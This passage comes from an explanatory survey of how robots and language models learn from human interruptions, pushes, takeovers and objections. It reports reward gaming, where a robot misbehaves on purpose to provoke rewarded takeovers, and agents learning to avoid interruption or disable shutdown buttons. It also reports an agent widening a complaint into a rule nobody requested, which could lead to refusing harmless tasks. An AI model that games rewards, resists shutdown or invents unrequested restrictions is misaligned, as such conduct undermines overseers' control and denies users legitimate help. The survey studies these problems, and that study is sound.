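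Each entry in the record is only "on" or "off", but the robot learns to predict probabilities from these entries. A neural network takes the current camera image and a planned sequence of steering commands and estimates the probability of being disengaged at each step. The robot adds up these probabilities and prefers the plan with the lowest total. If a path close to a hedge has probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 over three steps, its total is 1.0. If a path down the middle has 0.1 at each step, its total is 0.3, so the robot prefers the middle. The robot compares thousands of plans, carries out the first command of the best one, then plans again. In training, every step after a disengagement also counts as disengaged, so a plan that fails early gets a higher total than one that fails late.

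The training data covered 17.4 km and six hours of driving, with 1,926 disengagements, or one every 9 metres. On 2.3 km of new pavement, the trained robot averaged 87.5 metres between disengagements. A network trained to copy the driving in the same data, with everything within 2 metres of a disengagement left out, averaged 13.4 metres. The examples of failure therefore probably helped a lot.

A reinforcement-learning method that received −1 for each disengagement reached only 2.0 metres. It used the same signal as LaND but processed images differently, and Kahn and colleagues could not reproduce the rival methods exactly. The result therefore doesn't show that predicting a disengagement is always better than penalising it.

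More data from a new 1.3 km stretch raised the average distance between disengagements there from 101 to 218 metres. That is a drop from about 13 disengagements to 6, so the doubling is based on very few events.

LaND's robot could choose only its direction. If it had also controlled its speed, it might have avoided disengagement by standing still, which is rarely what the person wants. A record of stops shows only what to avoid, so something else has to make the robot move.

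### Pushes and the weights they change

When a person pushes a robot arm, the push can indicate both that something is wrong and which way the arm should move. Most robots treat a push as a disturbance, giving way safely and then returning to their original path when the person lets go. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) instead treat the push as an observation about the person's objective, which the robot can't see. They assume that the person pushes because the robot is doing the task incorrectly.

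Once the robot has turned the push into a complete path, it can compare that path with the one it had planned. Let the reward be a weighted sum of features, such as the height of a cup above the table and how far the cup tilts. Write Φ for a path's list of features and θ for the weights. The update, which members of the same team introduced in 2017, moves the weights by the difference in features:

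θ ← θ + α[Φ(pushed path) − Φ(planned path)]

Here α is again the learning rate. This update is a substitute for the Bayesian update in reward-rational choice that takes less computation. The robot keeps a single best guess at the weights instead of a probability for every possible reward function, so it can learn while the person is still touching it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot plans to carry a cup of coffee at height 5 with tilt 0. Its weights are 0 for height and −0.5 for tilt, so it avoids tilting the cup and ignores height. Its owner wants the cup carried low and pushes the arm down. Her push lowers the path to height 3 but also tips the cup slightly, to tilt 1. Height has changed by −2 and tilt by +1, so with α = 0.1, the weight for height becomes −0.2 and the weight for tilt becomes −0.4.

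Before the push, the robot scored its own path 0.5 higher than the pushed one. Now it scores them equally, and a low, level path would score highest. Because the push changed the weights, the robot will also carry the next cup lower.

The change in the second weight is a mistake, because the owner did not mean to correct the tilt. After five pushes like this one, the robot would give no weight to keeping the cup level. People push imprecisely, so Losey and colleagues try to reduce such unintended learning. One simple way is to change only the weight of the feature that the push altered most, which here is height. This protects the coffee, but it ignores part of the correction if the owner did want to change two things at once. They report that learning from physical interaction improved task performance and left people more satisfied.

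### What to learn from a takeover

When a person takes over, she supplies a series of actions as well as an objection. A robot can learn by copying these actions. But if it copies only recorded demonstrations, a small error takes it into a situation that the demonstrator never met, where it makes a larger error. The total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

An earlier method, DAgger, reduces this to growth in proportion to the length. It lets the robot act and asks an expert what she would have done in the situations it reaches. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that the expert has to answer without fully controlling the vehicle. This can be dangerous, and her answers are likely to get worse because the vehicle seems to respond to her with a delay.

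In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot drive, takes over when she sees fit, and has full control until she hands it back. The robot then trains on what she did. It also learns a threshold for its own uncertainty, which helps predict where it will drive badly. In simulated and real driving tests, HG-DAgger did better than both DAgger and copying demonstrations alone.

Copying a person's intervention makes sense if she stepped in because she knew a nearly ideal action and could carry it out. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which this assumption is false. A safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies her will learn to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid the situation.

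RLIF learns from when a person intervenes. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1, every other step gets 0, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm maximises the total. This assumes that the person is more likely to step in when the robot has acted badly. They don't have to be good at the task themselves (driving, for example), as long as they are a reasonable judge of how well the robot does it.

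Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated experts whose judgement was better than their skill. When an expert's action was better than the robot's by a set margin, she stepped in 95% of the time. In a simulated walking task with an expert who performed at about 20% of a reference level, RLIF reached 103% of that level and HG-DAgger reached 12%. With an expert who exceeded the reference level, RLIF reached 109%. HG-DAgger reached 54% if the expert stepped in when her action differed enough from the robot's, but 113% if she stepped in at random 85% of the time. Copying the expert therefore works well if the expert is excellent and supplies enough examples.

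The timing of takeovers matters a lot in some tasks. When the experts intervened at random, RLIF's average score for rotating a pen with a robotic hand fell from 78 to 35. In a hopping task, it fell only from 109 to 91, still well above HG-DAgger's 49. Random takeovers don't indicate which actions were bad, so some of RLIF's advantage in the hopping task must come from something else, probably the algorithm's ability to learn from all the recorded data.

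They also tried RLIF with a human operator and a real robot arm. Within six rounds of practice, or about 20 minutes, the arm could fit a peg into a hole with a 1.5 mm tolerance every time. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth 95% of the time.

Peng, Mo and colleagues, in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, use both the person's actions and the fact that she intervened. During a takeover, their system records what she does and what the robot would have done. It trains the robot to give her action a value of +1 and its own rejected action a value of −1. These values spread to earlier steps because each step is worth γ times the best value at the next one. The method assumes that she stepped in because her action was good and the robot's was bad, and that she was content when she didn't step in.

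A simpler scheme, which gave the robot +1 whenever the person was in control, failed completely in preliminary experiments. The robot learned to misbehave all the time so that the person would take over and it would get the reward, much like the dog that paces outside the house for praise. Attaching the value to a particular action removes this incentive, because the robot has to choose an action worth −1 to provoke a takeover.

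The three methods can draw quite different lessons from one takeover. Suppose a delivery robot drifts towards the kerb and is about to turn further towards it when a person takes over and steers away. With γ = 0.9, the methods treat the three actions as follows:

| | Drifting towards the kerb | Turning further (rejected) | Steering away (the person) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Not used | Not used | Copied |
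| RLIF | Reward −1 | Not used | Reward 0 |
| Proxy value propagation | Value 0.9 | Value −1 | Value +1 |

RLIF penalizes the drift, which is right if the trouble began there. Proxy value propagation gives the drift a high value because it led to a situation where a good action, steering away, was available. The robot therefore learns how to get out of trouble but learns little about avoiding it. If the person reacts late, as people do, RLIF also penalizes the wrong step, and the learning algorithm has to carry the penalty back to earlier ones.

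Peng and colleagues tested their method in small grid worlds, two driving simulators and the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where people supervised using keyboards, gamepads and a steering wheel. The method learned faster and performed better than a conventional reinforcement learner. In a user study, it outperformed other methods that learn with a person in the loop and was more user-friendly. One reason may be that the researchers had removed the random variation from the agent's actions, after people reported that a jittery agent was exhausting to watch and correct.

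### Corrections in recent robot models

Recent robot models combine takeovers with the robot's own practice. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. After pre-training on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, it practises a particular task on real robots. Operators mark each trial as a success or a failure, and in some trials they take over to correct a mistake.

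A second network learns from these trials to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. An action counts as good if it leaves the robot sufficiently closer to finishing than this network had predicted. The model then trains on both good and bad actions, each with a text label that reads "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". When the model runs, it gets the positive label, so it can learn from bad actions without imitating them.

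Human corrections always get the positive label, whatever the second network predicts. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable if experts always correct well, an assumption close to HG-DAgger's. They also admit that even expert operators are inconsistent and can't improve subtle things such as overall speed. In their system, corrections mainly fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it might not find alone, while the robot's own trials refine the details.

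The researchers set a time limit for each task and measured how often the final model succeeded:

| Task | Time limit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | Over 90% |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | Over 90% |
| Fold, label and stack a cardboard box | 600 seconds | About 90% for folding and for labelling |
| Fold varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | Below 90% |

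For espresso and varied laundry, practice on the robots more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The model also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping and assembled boxes for real packaging in a factory.

The share of corrected data differed widely between tasks. For box assembly, each of two practice rounds had 600 autonomous trials and 360 trials with interventions, so people intervened in 37.5% of the trials. The share of corrected movements was presumably much smaller, because the robot still did part of the work in those 360 trials. For T-shirts and shorts, the researchers deliberately used no corrections, and successes per hour still rose by 50%. They also used only the robot's own trials to stop it from folding shirts with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 trials, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

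Marks of success and failure can therefore be enough if the robot already succeeds fairly often. Corrections are probably more valuable in long tasks that the robot would otherwise rarely finish. The tasks are too different for these results to show how much the corrections added.

Rescues could also bias the network that predicts progress. If operators mark a rescued trial as a success, the network learns to associate the trouble before the rescue with success, even though the trial succeeded only because a person stepped in. Similarly, proxy value propagation gives a high value to drifting towards the kerb.

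All these methods need someone to keep watching. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that earlier systems generally leave the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and work out the corrective action. It gives these jobs to a second learned agent, which trains alongside the robot's policy and also decides when to hand control back. A person remains outside the system as a safety backup. This extends the idea of the Blocker from vetoes to complete takeovers and raises the same concern as in Road Runner, that the policy may find situations the learned supervisor handles badly.

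### When a robot learns to avoid being interrupted

Suppose a robot sometimes carries cups that are too full, and its owner stops it whenever she notices. She usually sits in the hall, so most of the interruptions happen there. If the robot's camera shows the hall but not how full the cup is, the hall is all the interruptions appear to have in common. The robot will learn to avoid the hall and will keep carrying cups that are too full.

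A person may also interrupt a robot that has done nothing wrong. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a robot that can either sort boxes in a warehouse, for a reward of 0.6, or carry boxes in from outside, for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. Ignoring the time the robot takes to go out, these shutdowns reduce the average reward for the outdoor job to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside. The person never meant to discourage the outdoor job, which they wanted done more than the indoor one.

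A more capable agent might protect its reward by disabling the button that interrupts it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper: "Safely interruptible agents"* (2016), presented the paper as a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of building AI systems that don't resist human correction.

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour rather than as an event in its environment. While the interruption lasts, the agent follows a different policy, such as "go back inside". An agent is safely interruptible if, despite any number of interruptions during training, it eventually chooses the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

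Whether an agent meets this condition depends on its update rule. Q-learning, the rule given earlier for treating marks as reward, uses the value of the best action available next. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next. Suppose walking outside earns 0, then carrying a box earns 1 or going back empty-handed earns 0, and γ is 0.9. When it rains, the person forces the robot to go back.

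- Q-learning values walking outside at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in any weather, because carrying a box is still the best next action even if the robot didn't get to do it. This is better than sorting boxes for 0.6, so the robot keeps going out.
- Sarsa values it at 0.9 on dry days and 0 on wet ones, an average of 0.45. The robot stays inside.

Algorithms like Q-learning are called off-policy because they can learn the value of one way of behaving while following another. The robot learns from the forced return what going back is worth, but it doesn't lower the value it assigns to going out. Orseau and Armstrong show that a simple modification makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

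The most important condition in the proof for Q-learning is that the agent must keep trying every action in every situation. If a person always stops it at the same point, it can never learn what happens after that point. Orseau and Armstrong therefore have the agent ignore some button presses, and ignore fewer of them as training goes on. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the probability of ignoring a press at step t can be as high as 1/log t, which is still about 7% after a million steps. The proof also allows smaller probabilities, but an emergency button that sometimes does nothing is hard to accept on a real machine.

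Safe interruptibility conflicts with learning from interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) aims for agents that learn how their environment works "without learning the interruption pattern". LaND learns to predict exactly that pattern, and RLIF trains agents to minimise interruptions. RLIF also uses an off-policy algorithm, but its agents are still not indifferent to interruptions, because interruptions are part of the reward. If the warehouse robot lost 1 point for each trip that ended in a shutdown, Q-learning would value going outside at 0.9 on dry days and −0.1 on wet ones. The average is 0.4, so this robot would stay inside as well.

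The two approaches make opposite assumptions about what the robot already knows. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have given it a correct reward function, so it has nothing to learn from an interruption. Kahn and colleagues and Luo and colleagues assume that interruptions are its only source of reward, so it has to learn nearly everything from them. Most real systems fall in between, with a roughly correct reward and a supervisor who sometimes stops them for a fault and sometimes for an unrelated reason, such as rain.

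Part of the conflict comes from penalising the interruption itself. A robot that loses a point whenever someone steps in can raise its score by behaving better, but also by staying out of that person's sight or blocking the button. LaND's robot could only steer, so it had neither of those options. The Road Runner agent had more freedom, and its score rose when it found a place where the veto didn't work.

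A robot that treats an interruption as evidence, as in the off-switch game or Losey and colleagues' account of pushes, has less reason to hide from its owner. If crossing the rug is bad, it is equally bad when nobody is there, so the robot gains nothing by hiding. For a system that can resist its supervisor, this is a strong argument for learning a reward from interventions instead of adding a penalty for each one.

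A robot that treats interruptions as evidence still has to work out what they are evidence of. The warehouse robot could learn the right lesson if its sensors detected rain, because it could then see that every shutdown fell on a wet day. Otherwise the person has to supply the reason. With two buttons, one for "that was a mistake" and one for "stop, but not because of anything you did", the person could tell the robot which interruptions to learn from, but not whether the mistake was the hall or the overfull cup.

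## Working out what "that" refers to and how widely it applies

A robot is bringing its owner a full cup of coffee. It lifts the cup high off the counter, lets it tip slightly, turns towards her desk and carries it over her open laptop. She says "no, don't do that". To learn from this, the robot has to work out which moment she meant, what she disliked about it, and in which later situations she would object again. She may have meant the lift, the turn or the pass over the laptop. She may dislike the height, the tilt or the laptop being underneath. If the problem is the laptop, she may or may not mind an empty cup over it, or a full cup over her phone.

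For the rest of this trip, the robot doesn't need to know which reading is correct. It can satisfy all of them by lowering the cup, levelling it and going around the laptop. But that path is slower, and a robot that responded to every objection this way would soon be following many rules that nobody had asked for.

### Which moment she meant

Systems that learn from plus and minus keys shift each mark back in time by roughly a second or less, to allow for the time a person needs to react to a single act. An objection to a whole movement can come later, because people often watch before deciding that something is bad enough to stop. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, therefore looked at what a robot had been doing before the person stepped in. They used 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm picking up objects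 and putting them down.

The researchers wanted to learn a value function, which here gives each moment of the movement a number for how good it looks to the person. Nobody can observe these numbers, so they turned each correction into comparisons between moments and fitted numbers that agreed with the comparisons. They tried two assumptions about how the value changes before a correction. The first is that it falls at every step until the person intervenes, which would make the lift the best moment of the coffee trip and the crossing the worst. The second is that it rises to a peak and then falls, which would mean that the lift and the turn were progress and the trouble began near the laptop. They also compared the path the person steered the robot onto with the rest of its original plan, either as a whole or at 30 matched points.

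They then tested the fitted values on new corrections. One test was to infer where the person wanted the object to go, and the other was to forecast how soon she would step in. The goal error in this table measures how far the inferred goals are from the right answer, with 0 as a perfect score:

| Comparisons used | Goal error | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| New path against old plan, as a whole | 0.70 | 1.12 seconds |
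| New path against old plan, point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 seconds |
| Value falls until the correction | 0.16 | 0.94 seconds |
| Value peaks, then falls | 0.24 | 1.11 seconds |

The new path best predicted what the person wanted, and the run-up best predicted when she would object. A model with a separate value function for each did about as well on each test as the best single method for that test. It also worked about as well for people whose corrections it had not trained on.

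Both assumptions worked better when the method compared only neighbouring moments than when it compared all pairs of moments. Wang and Fitzgerald suggest that the timing of a correction may be better evidence of a local decline than of a ranking of everything the robot did. This explanation is doubtful because a chain of neighbouring comparisons implies the same complete ranking. The difference in performance may come from the training, which used only a random sample of the possible pairs.

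These results don't yet show that a robot would learn better from the run-up. The forecasting test gave the model the person's true goal, and no robot has acted on the learned values.

A cruder approach is to discard whatever came just before a correction. *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) did this while recording demonstrations for a two-armed robot. The operator described each step aloud and pressed one foot pedal for an ordinary instruction and another for a correction. The software then dropped the segment before each correction so that the robot would not copy the mistake. In a test with a simple controller, this raised the success rate for packing one item into a bag from 10% to 25%, or from two successes in 20 trials to five. The other differences were 5 percentage points or less, and one was a decrease.

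### Which feature was wrong

Even after the robot has worked out that a bare "no" refers to the crossing, it can't tell whether the problem was the height, the tilt or the laptop. A push does give a direction, but someone who pushes a seven-joint arm sideways will probably also lower and twist the cup, and under the basic update the robot learns from all three changes.

Losey and colleagues use a rule, first published by members of the team in 2018, of updating only the feature that changed most. They derived it by assuming that the person pushing the robot's arm is trying to change only one thing at any moment. For each feature, the robot would ideally work out how changing that feature's weight would change its best path, then pick the feature whose predicted change best matches her push. This takes too long while she is holding the arm, so the researchers assume that changing a weight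 mainly changes its own feature. With all features on the same scale, this gives the simpler rule.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the owner pushes the arm away from the laptop. Her push reduces the cup's closeness to the laptop by 0.5, lowers the cup by 0.1 and increases its tilt by 0.2. The robot changes only the weight for the laptop, which is what she wanted. If she grips the arm badly and increases the tilt by 0.6, the robot will change only the weight for tilt. It then learns that she likes tilted cups and learns nothing about the laptop. Updating all the weights would at least have taught it something about the laptop.

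In a simulation, a person who kept accidentally pulling the cup towards herself had to correct the one-feature robot during 3.56 time steps on average, compared with 5.24 for a robot that updated everything. When her pushes were perfect, the two robots behaved identically.

Twelve people then tried both rules on a real robot arm. When the robot carried the cup both too high and at the wrong angle, the one-feature rule learned weights closer to the right ones. When only the height was wrong, the one-feature rule was better at preserving the correct angle but worse at learning the height. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people felt less need to undo what the robot had learned. However, they did not spend significantly less time or force correcting it.

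People also make one correction to fix a problem caused by another. The owner might push the arm away from the laptop, notice that the cup is now tilted, and straighten it. A robot that treats these pushes as separate may conclude that she has two complaints when she has only one. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) proposes learning from connected corrections together, instead of comparing each one only with what the robot was doing before.

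### Objections that no known feature explains

All of this assumes the robot has the right feature on its list. If it represents only the cup's height above the table, a push away from the laptop will still change the height a little, and the robot will learn something about height that the owner never meant.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, detect this by asking whether her push was an efficient way to change the features the robot knows about. Let u be her push and u* the weakest push that would have changed those features by the same amount. The robot then estimates the rationality parameter β afresh from each push:

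β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of directions in which the push can act, and λ is how much effort is assumed to bother her. Suppose she pushes with a force of 5. If she pushes almost straight down, the weakest push with the same effect on height might be 4.9, so the difference between the squares is about 1. If she pushes mostly sideways, a push of 1 might have been enough, so the difference is 24 and the estimate of β is about 24 times lower.

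A low β means that the robot's features explain the push poorly. The robot converts β into a probability that its features explain the push at all, using examples from people whose intentions the researchers knew. The lower that probability, the less the robot changes its weights, from almost the full usual update for a push it can explain to almost none for one it can't.

In a test with twelve people, half of the tasks called for corrections to a feature the robot did not have. In those tasks, the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that trusted every push. In the other tasks, there was no measurable difference between the two. People also noticed less unintended learning in the robot that estimated β, but they did not rate it any better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because ignoring a push about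 the laptop stops the robot from learning something false but doesn't teach it about laptops.

The method also fails if a correction happens to fit a listed feature that the person did not have in mind. Bobu and colleagues asked people to show the arm how to carry a cup while keeping it away from their bodies. The robot had no feature for distance from the body, but it had one for distance from a laptop, and some of the paths people showed it also kept away from the laptop. From one such path, the robot became confident that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Paths that did not avoid the laptop reduced its confidence, so varied examples help. A longer list of features would make this mistake more likely, because almost any single correction would then fit one of them.

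A low β is also ambiguous, because the robot can't tell a clumsy person from one who wants something it has no feature for. A small update is sensible in both cases. If the person is clumsy, the robot should then wait for more pushes, but if it lacks a feature, it needs somebody to tell it what the feature is.

### Corrections in words

The correction "not over the laptop" names the feature at once, but it may still be unclear in other ways, and it helps only if the robot can turn the words into movement. Three robot systems from 2023 and 2024 differ in how they use a spoken or written correction and how long they keep it.

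Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues (2023), in *No, to the Right*, describe a system called LILAC in which a person and a robot arm share control. She steers with a joystick that has two axes, but the arm can move and turn in six ways. LILAC uses her words to decide what the two axes do:

a = Bz

where z is the position of the joystick, a is the movement of the arm, and B is a table of numbers that a neural network calculates from her latest utterance and, if needed, from the scene. After "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pushing the stick might move the arm towards the book. If she then says "tilt down a little bit", the same stick tilts the gripper.

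LILAC first uses GPT-3 to sort each utterance by whether its meaning depends on the objects present. "Towards the blue marker" depends on where the marker is, but "to the left" means the same thing wherever the objects are, so LILAC ignores the scene and can learn the phrase from a single example.

Twelve people used three systems: LILAC, a version of LILAC without corrections, and a robot that worked alone from an instruction. LILAC had the highest success rate at every stage of the tasks, and its lead was significant for grasping, moving the object and finishing. All three had trained on the same small set of demonstrations, so the robot working alone had far less data than such robots usually need.

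LILAC processes each utterance without the earlier ones, so it can't interpret "undo that" or "no, the other way". Cui and colleagues also found that "rotate" and "tilt" were ambiguous, because some people meant the direction as seen from where they stood and others as seen from the robot's side. LILAC drops a correction once the person presses a button to show that it has been dealt with, so the next cup of coffee would go over the laptop again unless she steered it away.

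The robot in *Yell At Your Robot* is controlled by two networks. The high-level policy uses camera images to pick a short command, such as "pick up the sponge", and the low-level policy turns that command into arm movements. When a person says "stop" followed by a correction, her words replace the high-level policy's command, and the arm responds at once. The system also saves her words with the images, including those from the two seconds before she spoke, to allow for her reaction time. Later training on these examples teaches the high-level policy to give similar commands itself and leaves the low-level policy unchanged.

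Shi and colleagues ran 20 trials of each task in each condition. The table gives the gains in success rate over the original robot, in percentage points, as a range across the stages of each task:

| Task | With a person correcting it | Alone, after training on corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Packing a bag | 25–50 | 20–45 |
| Making trail mix | 30–45 | 15–20 |
| Cleaning a plate | 15–25 | 15–25 |

Before this training, the high-level policy rarely gave corrective commands. Afterwards, it would tell the arm to open its gripper wider before retrying a grasp. In two of the three tasks, the robot did nearly as well alone as with a person talking to it. Shi and colleagues conclude that the low-level policy now limits performance, since even a person's correct instruction doesn't help if the arm can't carry it out.

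This method cannot learn from a bare "no". "Stop" interrupts the arm, but the high-level policy learns from the command that follows, such as "move to the left". The method also never records why she gave that command. In the coffee example, the network would presumably repeat "go round" when the cameras showed a similar desk, whether or not the cup was full.

Zha, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections*, store the lesson in words and numbers instead. Their system, DROC, uses a language model to plan tasks and to write the code that moves the robot. It handles a correction in four steps:

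1. It decides whether the correction concerns the plan or the execution of one skill. "You should open the drawer first" changes the plan, while "move a little bit to the right" changes a movement.
2. For a movement, it decides what the words depend on. "Keep going" refers to the last interaction, "now you can continue" to the first one, and "move right a little bit" to neither. It then looks up only that part of the history. This lets it understand some of the phrases that LILAC can't.
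3. It works out the direction and distance. If the robot is opening a drawer, "forward" probably means towards the drawer, and "a little bit" depends on the drawer's size.
4. When the skill or plan is finished, it summarises what could be useful again. This may be a limit of the robot ("it can only grasp one thing at a time"), a preference of the user, or a number such as how far to pull a drawer.

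For a new task, the language model picks stored tasks with a similar meaning. DROC then compares images of the objects and uses the closest match. The images are necessary because "open the bottom drawer" could describe two drawers with very different handles. The robot's limits and the user's preferences can apply to any task.

DROC needed half as many corrections in the first round as systems in which a language model writes robot code directly, and few or none after two iterations. But it also introduces a new risk, because the category in which DROC files a correction determines how widely the correction applies. If the language model files "not over the laptop" as a detail of bringing coffee, the robot may later carry soup over the laptop. The robot may also refuse to hand its owner a book across the desk if the same words are filed as a general preference.

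### How widely the objection holds

Suppose that the owner wants no open drinks over any electronic device, though she never says so. The robot could draw at least three rules from her objection:

| Later situation | This cup must not cross this laptop | No open drinks over electronics | Nothing may cross the desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same cup, full, over the laptop | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
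| A full glass over the phone on her desk | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The same cup, empty, over the laptop | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A book over the laptop | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

The rule about this cup and this laptop is too narrow because it leaves out the phone, and too wide because it still applies when the cup is empty. A designer therefore can't fix its scope just by making the rule broader or narrower. The scope depends on which features the rule mentions, so a robot that picks the wrong feature will also get the scope wrong.

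A robot that learns a reward function already applies a correction beyond the object that prompted it. Losey and colleagues point out that if a person corrects the robot to move closer to one table, it will also move closer to a second one, because both affect the same feature. In one of their simulations, a robot learned to avoid a laptop by itself after four corrections, while one that only bent its path in the direction of each push needed more help. But a weight on distance from laptops applies to every laptop, whatever the robot is carrying, and doesn't apply to phones.

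Language models have the same difficulty with feedback in words. A user might tell a model not to use emojis in emails to her boss. *RLVF* (2024) found that adding such feedback to the prompt leads the model to apply it where it isn't relevant, such as in a message to a friend.

From one piece of feedback, the paper's method generates requests to which the feedback applies and others to which it doesn't. It trains the model to prefer answers that follow the feedback when it applies, and penalises departures from the original model's answers when it doesn't. The trained model followed the feedback about as well as a model with the feedback in its prompt, but overgeneralised 30% less.

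The coffee robot, for example, would practise carrying a full cup near a phone, where its behaviour should change, and carrying a book near the laptop, where it shouldn't. This training depends on sorting the examples correctly. If phones are wrongly left outside the rule, the robot will learn to keep carrying drinks over them. Some newer training methods assign credit word by word, which can locate the fault within an answer more precisely but doesn't by itself determine where else the objection applies.

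Agents that save rules as text face the same choice, even though no training is involved. Summer Yue's agent turned a complaint about her inbox into a rule that also covered her calendar and "anything external". She may well have wanted the broader rule, but the agent couldn't have known that from her complaint alone.

### When to ask

The fault returns if a rule is too narrow, and the person loses something useful if it is too wide. Let q be the probability that her objection covers a new situation, N the loss if the robot wrongly ignores it there, and W the loss if the robot wrongly obeys it. The expected loss is qN from ignoring the objection and (1 − q)W from obeying it. As in the off-switch game, asking someone who answers reliably is worthwhile when the burden of the question on her is less than either expected loss.

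Suppose the robot could carry a full cup over her phone, and it thinks there is an even chance that her objection covers phones. In invented numbers, a ruined phone is a loss of 50 and a needless detour is a loss of 1, so the average loss is 25 for carrying on and 0.5 for the detour. If having to answer a question is a loss of 1 for her, the robot should take the detour without asking.

Now suppose the only free space for the cup is behind the laptop, and there is no way round. If the robot wrongly obeys, she gets no coffee, which loses 20. Even if the chance that her objection applies is only 30%, ignoring it loses 15 on average and obeying it loses 14. Asking her would lose 1, which is 13 less than obeying. Questions are therefore most valuable when both mistakes would cause large losses and the robot can't tell which is more likely.

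Asking is also more useful when the same situation will recur. Suppose that the robot will have to get past the phone ten times. If it takes the detour every time, there is an even chance that it loses 10 unnecessarily, which is an average loss of 5. Asking a single question that settles all ten trips loses only 1, so it is the better choice. The question has to be about the rule, such as "should I keep drinks away from all electronics?", because "may I pass over the phone now?" would settle only one trip.

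A rule that is too narrow is also easier to notice than one that is too wide. The owner sees the cup over her phone and objects again, so the robot gets another chance to learn. If the rule is too wide, the robot takes a longer route, and she may never notice. Since it no longer carries anything over the laptop, it never learns that she wouldn't have minded the book.

This suggests starting with a narrow rule when a repeated mistake would be easy to undo, and with a wide one when it could ruin a phone or delete someone's mail. The robot then needs a way to narrow a wide rule. We can't rely on people to notice from the robot's behaviour that a rule is too wide. Ten people who tried the learning arm built by Losey and colleagues found it no more predictable than an arm that ignored their pushes, although they thought it understood them much better. The robot could instead propose an exception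 when one would be useful and a mistake would do little harm. For example, if it is holding an empty cup and avoiding the laptop would mean a long detour, it could ask whether it may carry this cup over the laptop.

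## Training language models on users' objections

Chatbot users mostly object by writing another message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" and gets the reply "YES, water is wet." She writes back, "I said YES or NO only." Most current models can then answer correctly, because her objection is in their context. The next conversation starts without it, so the model may well add "water is wet" again.

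To make the improvement last, developers have to update the model's weights, the adjustable numbers in its neural network, using the user's follow-up message. They can train the model on a better answer, reduce the objection to a score or a comparison, or use the change the objection causes in the probabilities the model gives to its own words.

### Training on a better answer

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called imitation learning from language feedback. A model writes a first answer, a person comments on it, and the comment guides a rewrite. A language model checks the rewrite by answering a question such as whether the new text incorporates the feedback. The original model then trains to produce the accepted rewrite from the original request alone. Leaving out the comment helps the model apply the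 lesson to later users' requests, which will arrive without one. In the water example, the model would train to answer the first message with "YES".

The drawback is that a model trained on the rewrite imitates every word of it, including changes nobody asked for. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, point out that a model correcting one factual error may also reorganise the answer or change its style.

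### Scores and pairs

Developers can also train on comparisons. *WildFeedback* (2024) builds pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer from real conversations. In the water example, "YES" would be preferred to "YES, water is wet."

The usual way to train on pairs is direct preference optimisation. It starts from the same exponential choice formula as reward-rational choice, with only two options, and uses the model itself as the reward function. If π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before training and k is a constant, an answer's reward is k × log(π(y) / π₀(y)). The probability that a person prefers y⁺ to y⁻ is then

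P = 1 / (1 + exp(−k[log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻))]))

Training adjusts π to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. This raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, without a separate reward model.

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) use a user's long-term conversation history as well as her objections. They report clear gains over strong alternatives when they measure results separately for each user. They trained on fixed data and expect much larger gains from a model that keeps updating while people use it.

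Training on scores requires even less information than training on pairs. A method called KTO, for example, needs only a label for whether each answer was desirable. But an "undesirable" label on "YES, water is wet." leaves out what the user's message showed about whether the fault was the "YES", the extra words or the claim about water.

### Rescoring the answer in hindsight

Kleine Buening and colleagues' method keeps the content of the objection and doesn't need a rewritten answer. It has four steps:

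1. The model answers a prompt x with an answer y.
2. The user sends a follow-up message o.
3. The same model receives x again, this time with o added and an instruction to use this future message as a guide. It doesn't write a new answer. It only computes how likely it would now be to write each token (a word or part of a word) of the old one.
4. Training makes the tokens whose probability rose more likely and the tokens whose probability fell less likely.

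The signal for the i-th token is its advantage:

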